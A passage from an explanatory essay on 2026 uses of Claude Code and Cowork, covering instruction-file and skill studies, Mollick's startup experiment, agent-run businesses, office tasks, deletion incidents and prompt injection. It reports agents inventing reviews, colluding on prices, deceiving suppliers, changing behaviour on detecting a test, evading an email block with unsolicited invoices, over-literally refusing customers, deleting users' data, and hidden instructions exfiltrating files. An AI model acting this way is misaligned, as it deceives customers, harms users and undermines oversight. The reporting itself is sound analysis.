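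Reviewers can easily miss such a line. SkillsBench, a public benchmark, accepts submissions only after automated checks and a human review, but *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) found leftover skill folders in four of its tasks. The folders held 53 files in total, some containing only unfinished code. They did no measurable harm, but reviewers who let whole leftover folders through could also miss one malicious sentence. Since the January release, any later change to a skill file takes effect in the middle of a session, so checking the skill once before installing it is less useful.

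A project's instruction files can carry the same risk. Examples are CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, a similar file that many other coding agents read. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes two defences. Google's Gemini CLI loads a project's instruction files only if the user trusts the folder, while an agent called Hermes scans them for known patterns of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds one. Such a scan will probably miss an attack worded as a polite request, such as one to upload log files so that support staff can help.

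Anthropic later responded with auto mode, which automatically screens the agent's actions, and released it to the public on 24 March 2026. The screening model compares actions with the user's request, so it might well stop a font check that contacts an unknown address. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that outside testers had attacked auto mode and that Anthropic had mitigated every problem they found, though auto mode does not catch everything. Users in January did not have this protection, and if they ran a loop overnight with permission prompts disabled, nobody was watching the agent either. Cherny disabled prompts only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do less damage.

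### What instruction files change

The first evaluation of instruction files, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026), found that agents with such a file finished tasks in 130 seconds on average, compared with 163 without one, and wrote 20% fewer output tokens. It did not measure whether the agents solved more tasks.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested that a month later. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and added 300 tasks from an established benchmark. Four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, attempted the tasks with no file, with a file the agent had generated, and, where one existed, with the developers' file. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 and 2 percentage points on the two sets, which could easily be chance, and raised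 costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and Claude Code was the only agent they did not help.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But project overviews, which Anthropic and other companies recommend including, did not help the agents find the right files any sooner. The agents could already find files by searching.

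*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) looked at why the files made so little difference. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53% of the tasks without a file and 56% with one, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. The near misses are more informative. In one, the agent built the right optimisation but introduced a bug, and in another it retried after a login had expired instead of renewing it beforehand. No fact about the project would have prevented either mistake.

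In one of Khatri's three projects, the file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This rests on five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards. But it suggests how a file could save time in one study and add cost in another. A warning about a slow mistake can save far more time than it takes to read, while a description of folders that the agent can see for itself only adds reading.

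These tests also leave out some of the reasons people write such files. A team may want every error message in a certain style, but a solution that ignores the style will still pass. *A Few Pages of Markdown* found that complexity rose less with more developed instructions, which is another possible benefit that pass rates do not measure.

### Whether skills help

The results of studies on skills appear to conflict. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that experts had chosen for each task. Han and colleagues took 98 public programming skills and wrote ten tasks for each, based on what the skill was supposed to teach. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang (2026) tested skills for web development and also compared them with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of the advice from that of a longer prompt.

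| Study | Skills tested | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chosen by experts, all fields | 33.9% to 50.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Chosen by experts, software engineering only | 37.6% to 49.2% |
| Han and colleagues | Public programming skills | 76.6% to 76.9% |
| Yang | Web development skills | Down by 1.3% to 4.2% |

The difference probably comes from how much the model already knows. Li and colleagues found the largest gain, 28.8 points, in natural science, where tasks often depend on specialised procedures. Models have seen far more ordinary programming in training. Han and colleagues designed their tasks around the skills, which should have made the skills look more useful, but still found no significant effect for 92 of the 98.

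Four of the other six skills helped and two did harm. The best raised the score by 17.7 points because it led the agent to use the software library the task called for. The worst lowered it by 17 points because the agent copied the skill's templates even where they contradicted the task, for instance by putting files in the wrong place. Yang also found that skills raised token costs by 72% to 394%. Within the useful skills, Yang found that warnings about what to avoid worked better than long examples.

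Part of the gain in SkillsBench came from the marking. One task asked for a distance related to an earthquake, and the marking program accepted only answers within 10 metres of its own. Zhang and Long tried three ways of calculating the distance, and only the map projection named in the skill passed. An agent without the skill had no way to know which method would pass. Leaving out this task and two similar ones reduced the average gain in their data from 17.6 points to 15.3, so most of the benefit was real. They found significant gains on 30 of 83 tasks and no significant losses, though with so few runs per task they could have missed moderate ones.

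Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before attempting each task. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did 8.1 points worse this way than with no skills at all. Writing the skills took effort away from the task, the agent sometimes failed to find what it had written, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. This counts against asking for a skill in advance and trusting the result. It doesn't settle whether users in January were right to have Claude write skills, since many did so after correcting its mistakes and could include what they had learned.

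Larger collections seem to help less. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a gain in SkillsBench of 18.6 points with two or three modules and 5.9 with four or more. This suggests caution about large sets such as Superpowers, although those results concern expertise for particular tasks and Superpowers mostly teaches a working method. In November 2026 *SkillBuffBench* (2026) noted that nearly all the evidence came from skills someone had picked for the task. It proposed testing whether agents can choose well from a whole installed library, as they have to in daily use, but had no results yet.

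### Shorter instructions for newer models

Anthropic has since removed many of its own instructions from Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before anything the user types. In the July 2026 interview with Willison, Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar said the team had cut this prompt by 80% for its newest models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Shihipar explained that the old prompt had constrained the models too much. He said early versions of Opus needed a lot of examples, but the newer models came up with better ideas than those in the examples. Prohibitions also caused trouble, because the model gave them a lot of weight and became confused when a skill or the user's request conflicted with them.

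Even Cherny's favourite advice, to have Claude verify its work, needed softening. The old prompt told Claude always to verify changes to the user interface, but Wu pointed out that someone who wants one word replaced quickly may not want the agent to start the program and test it.

Anthropic did not publish the tests behind the cut, but OpenAI reported similar results for its own models. In a sample of its internal tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and lowered costs by 33% to 67%. The cut means that a setup tuned to one model can hold back the next, so users have reason to test theirs again after each upgrade. It does not prove that detailed instructions were useless for Opus 4.5, because older Claude models still get the full text. At Anthropic's conference that year, participants in the workshop *How we Claude Code* (2026) ran the same task with a standard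 and a customised setup to see the difference.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 4 August, Yegge wrote that his system, Gas Town, had worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with 4.7. He said the new model always tried to fix two more things in Gas Town before starting any real work. Yegge had intended the system for other projects, but he had only ever used it to build Gas Town.

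## Ethan Mollick asks for a business that earns $1,000 a month

In early January 2026 Ethan Mollick, the business professor who writes One Useful Thing, asked Claude Code with Opus 4.5 for a web or software startup idea "that will make me $1000 a month", and told it to do all the work of inventing and building it. Success would depend on customers, whereas Steinberger, Huntley and Yegge had judged their agents by the software they produced. Mollick said he would only "run some program you give me once" and should not need to know any programming.

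Claude Code asked him three multiple-choice questions and decided to sell professionals sets of 500 prompts (ready-made instructions for AI models) for $39. It then worked for 74 minutes without further input and created hundreds of files of code and prompts. At the end it gave him one file to run, which built the website and put it online with a working payment link.

At $39 a set, 26 sales a month would bring in $1,014, before payment fees and the cost of finding customers. Mollick strongly suspected that the site would reach the target if he ignored his conscience. The agent built a working shop from a single request, but Mollick removed the sales link, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would buy from it.

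### The fake reviews

Mollick felt guilty because the site was full of what he called "very sketchy fake marketing claims", including invented customer reviews. He hadn't asked for them, but he had asked for a business that would earn money. The model probably invented the reviews because sales pages usually quote satisfied customers and a new shop has none.

He then asked Claude Code to test the live site as several kinds of customer. The agent took control of his browser, scrolled through the pages and wrote a fairly favourable report. Mollick knew that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so he asked for a more critical report. In the second one, the agent identified the site's problems better and pointed out the fake reviews, which it had published itself.

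The fake customer reviews were easy to spot, since the site had never made a sale. The agent could recognise the problem but reported it only when Mollick asked for criticism, and a less wary owner would have stopped at the favourable report. Asking for harsh criticism only partly solves this, because a model told to find fault will probably find some in a good site too.

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, agreed that the site could earn the money if its owner didn't mind cheating people. One of Mollick's readers proposed a proper trial in AI Village, a public project in which AI agents pursue goals, with a new site and no lies to customers. That would be a harder test than Mollick had imagined, since fake reviews presumably increase sales.

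### Who would buy the prompts

Another reader doubted that the site would make $1,000 a month for "anyone but Ethan Mollick", who could send a large readership to it. In the comments on One Useful Thing, Mollick replied that he didn't know. He wrote that many people made money from prompt packages and classes, and that the target required few sales. Claude had also proposed an elaborate marketing strategy that he had left out of the post. But he called success far from certain, which was more cautious than the post. He said his main point was that AI had crossed a threshold of capability.

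Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, had not tried Claude Code but accepted for the sake of argument that it could do everything Mollick described. He objected that the income would not last, because nothing stops other people from giving the same instruction. The market would have "infinite sellers and extremely finite buyers". He predicted that a few early users would make $1,000 in the first month and boast about it, and that millions of near-identical sites would follow in the second. By the fourth month, Anthropic and Google would be selling agents that help people avoid the junk.

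The argument doesn't depend on the timetable, which was half satire. A million such shops would together need 26 million sales a month. One of Mollick's readers already knew of hundreds of people selling prompt packs and similar products they had made with Claude in half an hour.

One reader argued that once buyers know Claude can write the prompts for them, the set is worth at most the $20 a month that a subscription costs. Someone else answered that buyers pay for results, whatever effort went into them. The reply was that the value would then have to come from human judgement, and that seven prompts Mollick had found useful himself would be worth paying for. Another reader asked whether the 500 prompts were any good, which Mollick's post had not discussed.

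### Vending machines, real and simulated

Anthropic had already spent months testing whether an AI model could run a small business. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, set up in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, with a Claude model called Claudius as shopkeeper. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The second phase used Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. By December 2025, few weeks ended in a loss.

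One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. It could also now see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's attempt to add an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

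People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agents got into trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested a machine in their newsroom helped its AI managers less. According to Futurism, those managers started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

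Office shops are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged $8,018, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with $15,515. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned.

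Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a competition between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026).

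Three newer models did not collude, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Like the builder of Mollick's site, these agents had a financial target, and they invented or hid facts to reach it.

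A model may behave differently if it detects that the customers aren't real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details of the paper describing it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how it would run a real shop, and good conduct in a simulation may be a poor guide for the same reason.

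### Agents with real bank accounts

Several groups tried the experiment with real money later in 2026. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol received an existing iPhone app with 61 users, a computer and $350, and had 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users and no new revenue. It made some sound changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The experiment lost $447 in all.

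Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) tested an instruction closer to Mollick's. Seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. The experiment cost nearly $3,200, mostly for running the models.

Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite the résumés of people who had posted in a public job-seekers' thread, and one of them complained of getting about three emails a day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold paid reviews of open-source software. When email providers blocked its messages, it got around the block by having the payment company send 50 strangers invoices for work they had not ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded it was "a legitimate sales action". The invoices from Qwen and Grok totaled $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped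 both agents and cancelled the invoices.

The seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors between them. This supports the reader who thought sales would come from Mollick's audience. The models could build a product within hours, but hardly anyone knew it existed.

Andon Labs put an AI manager called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local news report from September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded Luna of the attendance policy it had written.

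The best test of Mollick's idea so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. Three of the strongest models available each invented and ran five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and an email address. The agents could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. They also had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot, a rule that would probably have excluded Mollick's 500 prompts.

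| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it did little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, made 21 requests for human help, and turned away paying customers because it applied the delivery rule too literally.

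Fable was the only model that sold steadily, mainly same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,700, or $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. The builders' reports came closest to breaking even, at about $112 spent for every $79 earned.

Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At Fable's rate, Mollick's site would need about 1,500 visitors a month to make 26 sales. He could probably have sent that many from his newsletter, but someone without a large following would have to pay for most of those visitors.

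Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up and promised customers things it did not have. The ban on unsolicited messages ruled out the spam seen in earlier tests, so it's hard to tell how much the models themselves had improved.

Five businesses per model over three days is a small sample, and many successful companies would have lost money in their first 77 hours. Andon Labs concluded that AI models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Nearly a year after Mollick's post, much stronger models had not shown that they could earn $1,000 a month by themselves.

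### Four-day startups

Mollick also ran a test in which people stayed in charge. In *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing), he describes a January class at the University of Pennsylvania that had four days to create startups. Most of the students were in the executive MBA programme and also worked as doctors, managers or business leaders. Few had programmed before. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, financial models and pitches.

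Mollick estimated that the students got ten times as far towards a real startup as earlier students had in a whole semester without AI. Most prototypes had a working core feature, but only a couple were finished products or working companies. His fifteen years of teaching entrepreneurship give this estimate some weight, but he measured nothing and had no comparison group, and the class did not test sales.

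He thought the students did well because they knew their fields and could explain what they wanted and recognise bad work. To show when delegation pays, he took a task that would occupy a person for seven hours, gave the AI a 72% chance of doing it well enough, and allowed an hour to check the result. If the person redoes every failure, the average time is

average time = time spent on the AI + 0.28 × 7 hours

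The second term is just under two hours. Mollick put the average saving at three hours, which implies that writing the request and waiting take about an hour, on top of the hour for checking. Better instructions raise the chance of success, and an expert may need less time to check.

One reader thought this treated repeated attempts only as waste. The reader wrote that explaining an idea to an agent often makes people rethink it, and that evaluating the result always does. The students could change direction whenever a prototype disappointed them. In the $1,000 experiment, Mollick shaped the business before it went online only by answering three multiple-choice questions.

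## Office and personal work with Claude Code, and the launch of Cowork

Mollick wanted a business, but other newcomers to Claude Code in January 2026 wanted help with chores such as expenses, unanswered email and years of unsorted files. Anthropic had already seen this among its own staff. Boris Cherny told WIRED in *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic* that he had learned three months earlier that half the company's sales team used the tool every week. On 12 January, Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't want to use a terminal.

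### How a coding agent does an expense report

*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) described Claude Code as a general agent disguised as a developer tool. It can help with any task that a computer can do by running code or terminal commands, which includes most office work. Word documents and Excel spreadsheets, for example, are compressed bundles of text files that a short script can unpack, edit and repack. The agent can access email and calendars through MCP connectors and use most websites through a browser. If it can't access a program in any of these ways, it can take screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard.

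Suppose a consultant has three months of card statements as PDF files and needs an expense report. The agent lists the files in the folder and extracts the text of one statement to see how the bank lays it out. It then writes a script that picks out the date, merchant and amount of every transaction in all three files. To check the script, it adds up each month's transactions and compares the sum with the total printed on the statement. Two months match, but March is $84 too high. The agent finds in the March transactions that the script counted a $42 refund as a purchase, and corrects the script.

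Sorting the transactions takes judgement, so the model reads the merchants' names itself. Airlines and hotels are easy to categorize. For a $61 restaurant bill on a Saturday, it can check the consultant's calendar for a client meeting, and ask the consultant if it finds none. It then creates a spreadsheet with a total for each category. If the consultant's company handles expenses through a website, the agent can also fill in the form there and stop before submitting it.

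The printed totals are a good check on the amounts but not on the sorting. If the agent files a family dinner under client meals, every sum still matches, and the consultant will find the mistake only by reading the list.

### What people used it for

The uses reporters described in January varied widely in how easily users could check the results. Someone who recovers wedding photos from a corrupted drive can open the files to check them. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote that he had used Claude Code to build software to analyse his own MRI scan, according to Olson. He could see whether the program displayed the scan, but he would need a radiologist to check any analysis of it. Olson also mentions people analysing federal economic data, where a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one.

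People also commonly used Claude Code for email and calendars. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, had it plan his day from his to-do list and calendars, and look for emails he had sent in the past two weeks that still needed a response. The developer Nader Dabit showed it a task in the browser once and had it repeat it fifty times. When Zvi Mowshowitz needed someone's contact details, it found them in a stored certificate of insurance, where he was sure he would never have looked. Cherny told Nolan in an interview that he used Cowork to message colleagues who hadn't updated shared spreadsheets, and that he had heard of a researcher using it to search museum archives for basketry.

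The most discussed account came from Molly Cantillon, founder of the company NOX. Marginal Revolution's *The Molly Cantillon manifesto, A Personal Panopticon* (2026) reprints a long extract from her essay. She wrote that she had started running her life out of Claude Code a few months earlier. Eight copies ran in parallel, each in its own folder, for her company, its metrics and growth, email, trades, health, writing and personal affairs. They shared information through files and texted her when they finished a job. She wrote that they had found $2,000 of subscriptions she didn't know she was paying for, drafted replies to all her email, and worked through a dozen citations from San Francisco's transport agency that she had ignored. Another project connected a projector to her sleep tracker to wake her after exactly six hours.

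Her agents also prepared a financial briefing every morning. She wrote that it had flagged a congressman's purchase of Netflix shares three weeks before "the Warner Bros deal". One such success is weak evidence of the system's value, because she didn't report how many other flagged trades led to nothing. The refunded subscriptions are a better example, because she could count the money she got back.

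The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the extract, expected it to be one of the most important essays of the year. Others thought Claude had written it. The pseudonymous AI commentator roon called it "egregiously recognizable claudeslop", and another critic was mainly annoyed that people lied when asked who had written such texts. Cantillon denied that Claude was the author, and nobody proved otherwise. Mowshowitz asked whether Claude's authorship would make the process more or less impressive. It would at least show that the writing agent worked. But no one outside Cantillon's company checked the details, and readers would have less reason to trust them if they came from a language model, which can invent a good anecdote.

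### Academic work that researchers checked

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had Claude Code repeat and extend a study he and three colleagues published in 2020. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, he said he first gave the old paper and its data to the ordinary Claude chatbot and asked for a plan. He released the resulting paper on 3 January. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then collected the new data and redid the main analysis himself. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science* (Straus and Hall, 2026) describes what he found.

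The original study used election results from counties in California, Utah and Washington to test whether sending every voter a postal ballot helps one party. Claude Code reproduced the study's estimates exactly. In less than an hour, with very little supervision, it also added results from 2020, 2022 and 2024 and wrote a new paper. It correctly dated the change in voting rules for 29 of 30 California counties, and the human researchers had at first made the same mistake about the remaining county. It left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. In its main specification, it estimated that postal voting raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.3 percentage points, while Straus estimated 0.4.

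Straus also noticed a more serious problem. Claude Code used the original study's definition without checking whether it still applied, and counted a California county as having universal postal voting from the date it adopted a certain state law. But from 2020 California sent a ballot to every voter, whether or not their county had adopted that law. By then all three states had universal postal voting, so the new elections offered hardly any comparison between counties with and without it. When Straus took the California change into account, his estimate rose from 0.4 points to 0.9. The audit's executive summary doesn't mention this problem, although it matters more than most of the errors listed there.

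Claude Code did worse where it went beyond the original study. It skipped a comparison Hall had asked for, of the effects before and after 2018. Straus made the comparison himself, and in one version the gain in turnout fell from 2.3 points to about 0.1 after 2018. A result like that might have led a researcher to ask what had changed in California. Claude Code also dropped the 2024 election from one check, though the instructions had suggested dropping 2020, and its paper described one analysis in a way that didn't match the code. Straus and Hall concluded that agents need expert oversight to produce accurate new papers but could greatly change how researchers work.

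Claude Code also did well in later tests of repeating existing work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the original data and code of published studies. Claude Code got 93.4% of the individual tasks right and reproduced 78.0% of the papers, compared with 62.1% and 35.8% for Codex. The benchmark tests agents on findings that can be reproduced, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a flawed study.

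### Cowork

Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), says the company had expected developers to use Claude Code for programming, but they soon used it for almost everything else too. Cherny's team built Cowork in about ten days, largely with Claude Code. The first version ran only on Macs and was available only to Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got it on 16 January, businesses a week later, and Windows users on 10 February.

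A Cowork user connects a folder and describes a task. Claude makes a plan, shows its progress, and asks before taking significant actions. Willison connected his folder of blog drafts and asked which recent unpublished ones were closest to ready. Claude found 46 drafts from the past three months, ran 44 searches of his website, and recommended three drafts. He called it a good response, though one of the three was a set of instructions he had already published elsewhere and never meant for the blog.

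He concluded that Cowork was ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox already set up. He then had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork started a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one. Later in the year, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that the agent loop ran directly on the user's computer and could read and write files in the connected folders, while commands and any code Claude wrote ran in the virtual machine.

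A virtual machine prevents a faulty command from affecting the rest of the computer, but it cannot fully protect the files the user has connected, because the agent needs to be able to change them.

Anthropic gradually merged Cowork with its chatbot. On 7 July it began offering Cowork on the web and on phones. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* explains that scheduled tasks could now run while the user's devices were switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that in August the two products began to share a memory of what they learned about the user, by default on consumer plans. The full merger began on 16 September and left Claude Code separate, but users no longer had to choose between the chatbot and the agent before starting a task.

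The merged product asks before it acts unless the user changes the setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, pointed out that the merged product could cost more to run. She cited a Stanford study in which agents working on coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat, so sending easy questions through the agent would be wasteful.

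### Deleted files

Accidental deletion was a known danger before Cowork existed. On 9 December, Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was meant to remove three folders named tests, patches and plan, but it ended with "~/", which stands for the user's entire home folder. It used "rm -rf", which deletes folders and everything in them without asking or moving anything to the trash.

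Anthropic warned at Cowork's launch that Claude could delete files if told to and might misinterpret its instructions. Nolan reported on 24 January that, within two weeks of the launch, a user had accidentally removed some files and Anthropic had added a protection requiring Cowork to get explicit permission before deleting anything permanently.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, lost far more on 7 February, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. He had asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of her photos, including photos of their children and friends' weddings. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000. Claude told him that its script had run "rm -rf" on a folder it had treated as separate and empty, according to Landymore, in *Blundering Husband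 Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. The photos weren't in the trash. Apple support told Davidov about an iCloud feature that restores files from an earlier date, and he got them back.

A permission prompt is a weak defence against this kind of mistake. Davidov wanted Cowork to delete some files, so he had reason to approve a deletion, and a prompt based on the agent's own description would have listed the folder as empty. Moving files to the trash, or working on a copy, would have protected the photos despite the agent's error. Much like Mollick, Davidov advised keeping the agent away from anything hard to repair.

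Experienced programmers lost data too. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code while moving a website to a new server. Claude Code ran commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases from a written description. The commands deleted the live system and its backups, which held two and a half years of data, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

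In November 2026, Cowork still asked by default before deleting files permanently, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection doesn't cover computer use. When the agent operates other programs with the mouse and keyboard, it can delete files through them, including files outside the connected folders.

### Hidden instructions in ordinary files

Two days after Cowork's launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The instructions could be in a document the user had asked Cowork to work on. Researchers had already found the flaw in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it, according to Security Boulevard's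 *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that after the January report, Anthropic said it was updating the virtual machine to restrict access to files.

PromptArmor's attack was a demonstration, while Davidov and Grigorev lost data through the agent's mistakes. But a theft would be harder to notice than a missing folder, because the files would stay in place.

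Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files such as financial documents away from Cowork, and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to expect people who don't program to watch for such actions. The advice about financial documents is also awkward, because the launch post had suggested making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots, and card statements and receipts are financial documents.

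According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if Claude can both read material from outside the sources the user trusts and do something harmful. In the expense example, statements downloaded from the bank are fairly safe, but anyone can email the consultant a false invoice containing a hidden instruction. If Claude reads that invoice while it can also send email, both conditions are met. It would be safer for the consultant to have Claude prepare the spreadsheet without access to email or the web, and then submit the form by hand.

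A browser makes this harder because it is usually logged in to the user's accounts. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, warned companies not to treat Cowork as a chatbot with extra buttons, since it can act in any system the employee can reach. Anthropic advises against using Cowork's browser tools for anything involving sensitive information.

In October 2026, Anthropic moved new tasks for individual subscribers from their own computers to its servers. Each task runs in a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's home or company network. This protects the user's computer from faulty code, but any local file the agent opens now passes through Anthropic's servers. The risk of prompt injection is largely unchanged, because the agent can still read the same email and act through the same accounts. Anthropic scans incoming material for hidden instructions,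 but acknowledges that the chance of a successful attack is not zero.

### Whether the organising was worth doing

Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and entrepreneur, was glad to see people use Claude Code for more than programming, but some of these uses reminded him of the enthusiasm for note-taking apps. He wrote that sorting folders or having a model process old notes feels like work but produces nothing valuable. He compared reading AI summaries of books to getting all your food from smoothies. Ben Springwater guessed that 90% of the posts he saw on X were about creating systems for their own sake. He acknowledged that his life was fairly simple and that he might not be the right user.

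In *Archival Selves*, Rao compared people showing off their Claude Code projects to families in the 1970s making guests sit through their holiday slides. He found the projects, including his own, strangely alike given that the tool could make almost anything.

Mowshowitz replied that organising files may or may not be a good use of time, but is a good excuse to learn the tool. He agreed that some books lose their point in a summary, but thought others contained only a blog post's worth of ideas, which an AI could extract. The pseudonymous writer deepfates argued that personal software only has to be useful to its owner. By that standard, Springwater's objection is fair to many of the posts but not to Cantillon's subscriptions or Mowshowitz's insurance certificate, because both men got something they wanted.

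A system also has to save more time than it takes to set up. Mowshowitz estimated savings of ten minutes a day for his publishing tool. At that rate, it would take 60 working days to recover ten hours of setup. Many people who built a system in January would have known by spring whether they still used it, but few of the enthusiastic posts had a follow-up.

Data from May suggest that Cowork's users had mostly shifted to office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classified 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations. Business processes, such as reconciling spreadsheets and combining scattered updates into a report, made up 33.4%, and writing and presentations 16.4%. Personal uses made up about 5%, but the sample left out individual users, so it can't show how common personal use still was overall.

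Anthropic said in its July announcement that more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development. The category called software development did make up only 8.7% of use, but another 7% was the closely related work of running servers and other infrastructure.

Anthropic calls the two largest categories "the work around the work". This doesn't entirely answer Qureshi, because offices also produce status reports that nobody needs. The study recorded what people asked for, but not whether they used the result or how much time they saved. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Claude used more tokens on outputs with a higher estimated value. That suggests people gave it some important work, but it doesn't show how many hours they saved.

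Hall's experiment gives some idea of how time divides between producing work and checking it. Claude Code needed less than an hour to produce its paper. Straus dated his audit 8 January, five days after Hall released the paper, and he had to rebuild the new data himself to find out which parts were right.

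## Software made by people who cannot program

Graham Straus could find the flaws in Claude Code's paper on postal voting because he knew the subject and could redo the analysis. In January 2026 many people who can't read code were making software for the first time, and they had to judge their programs by using them.

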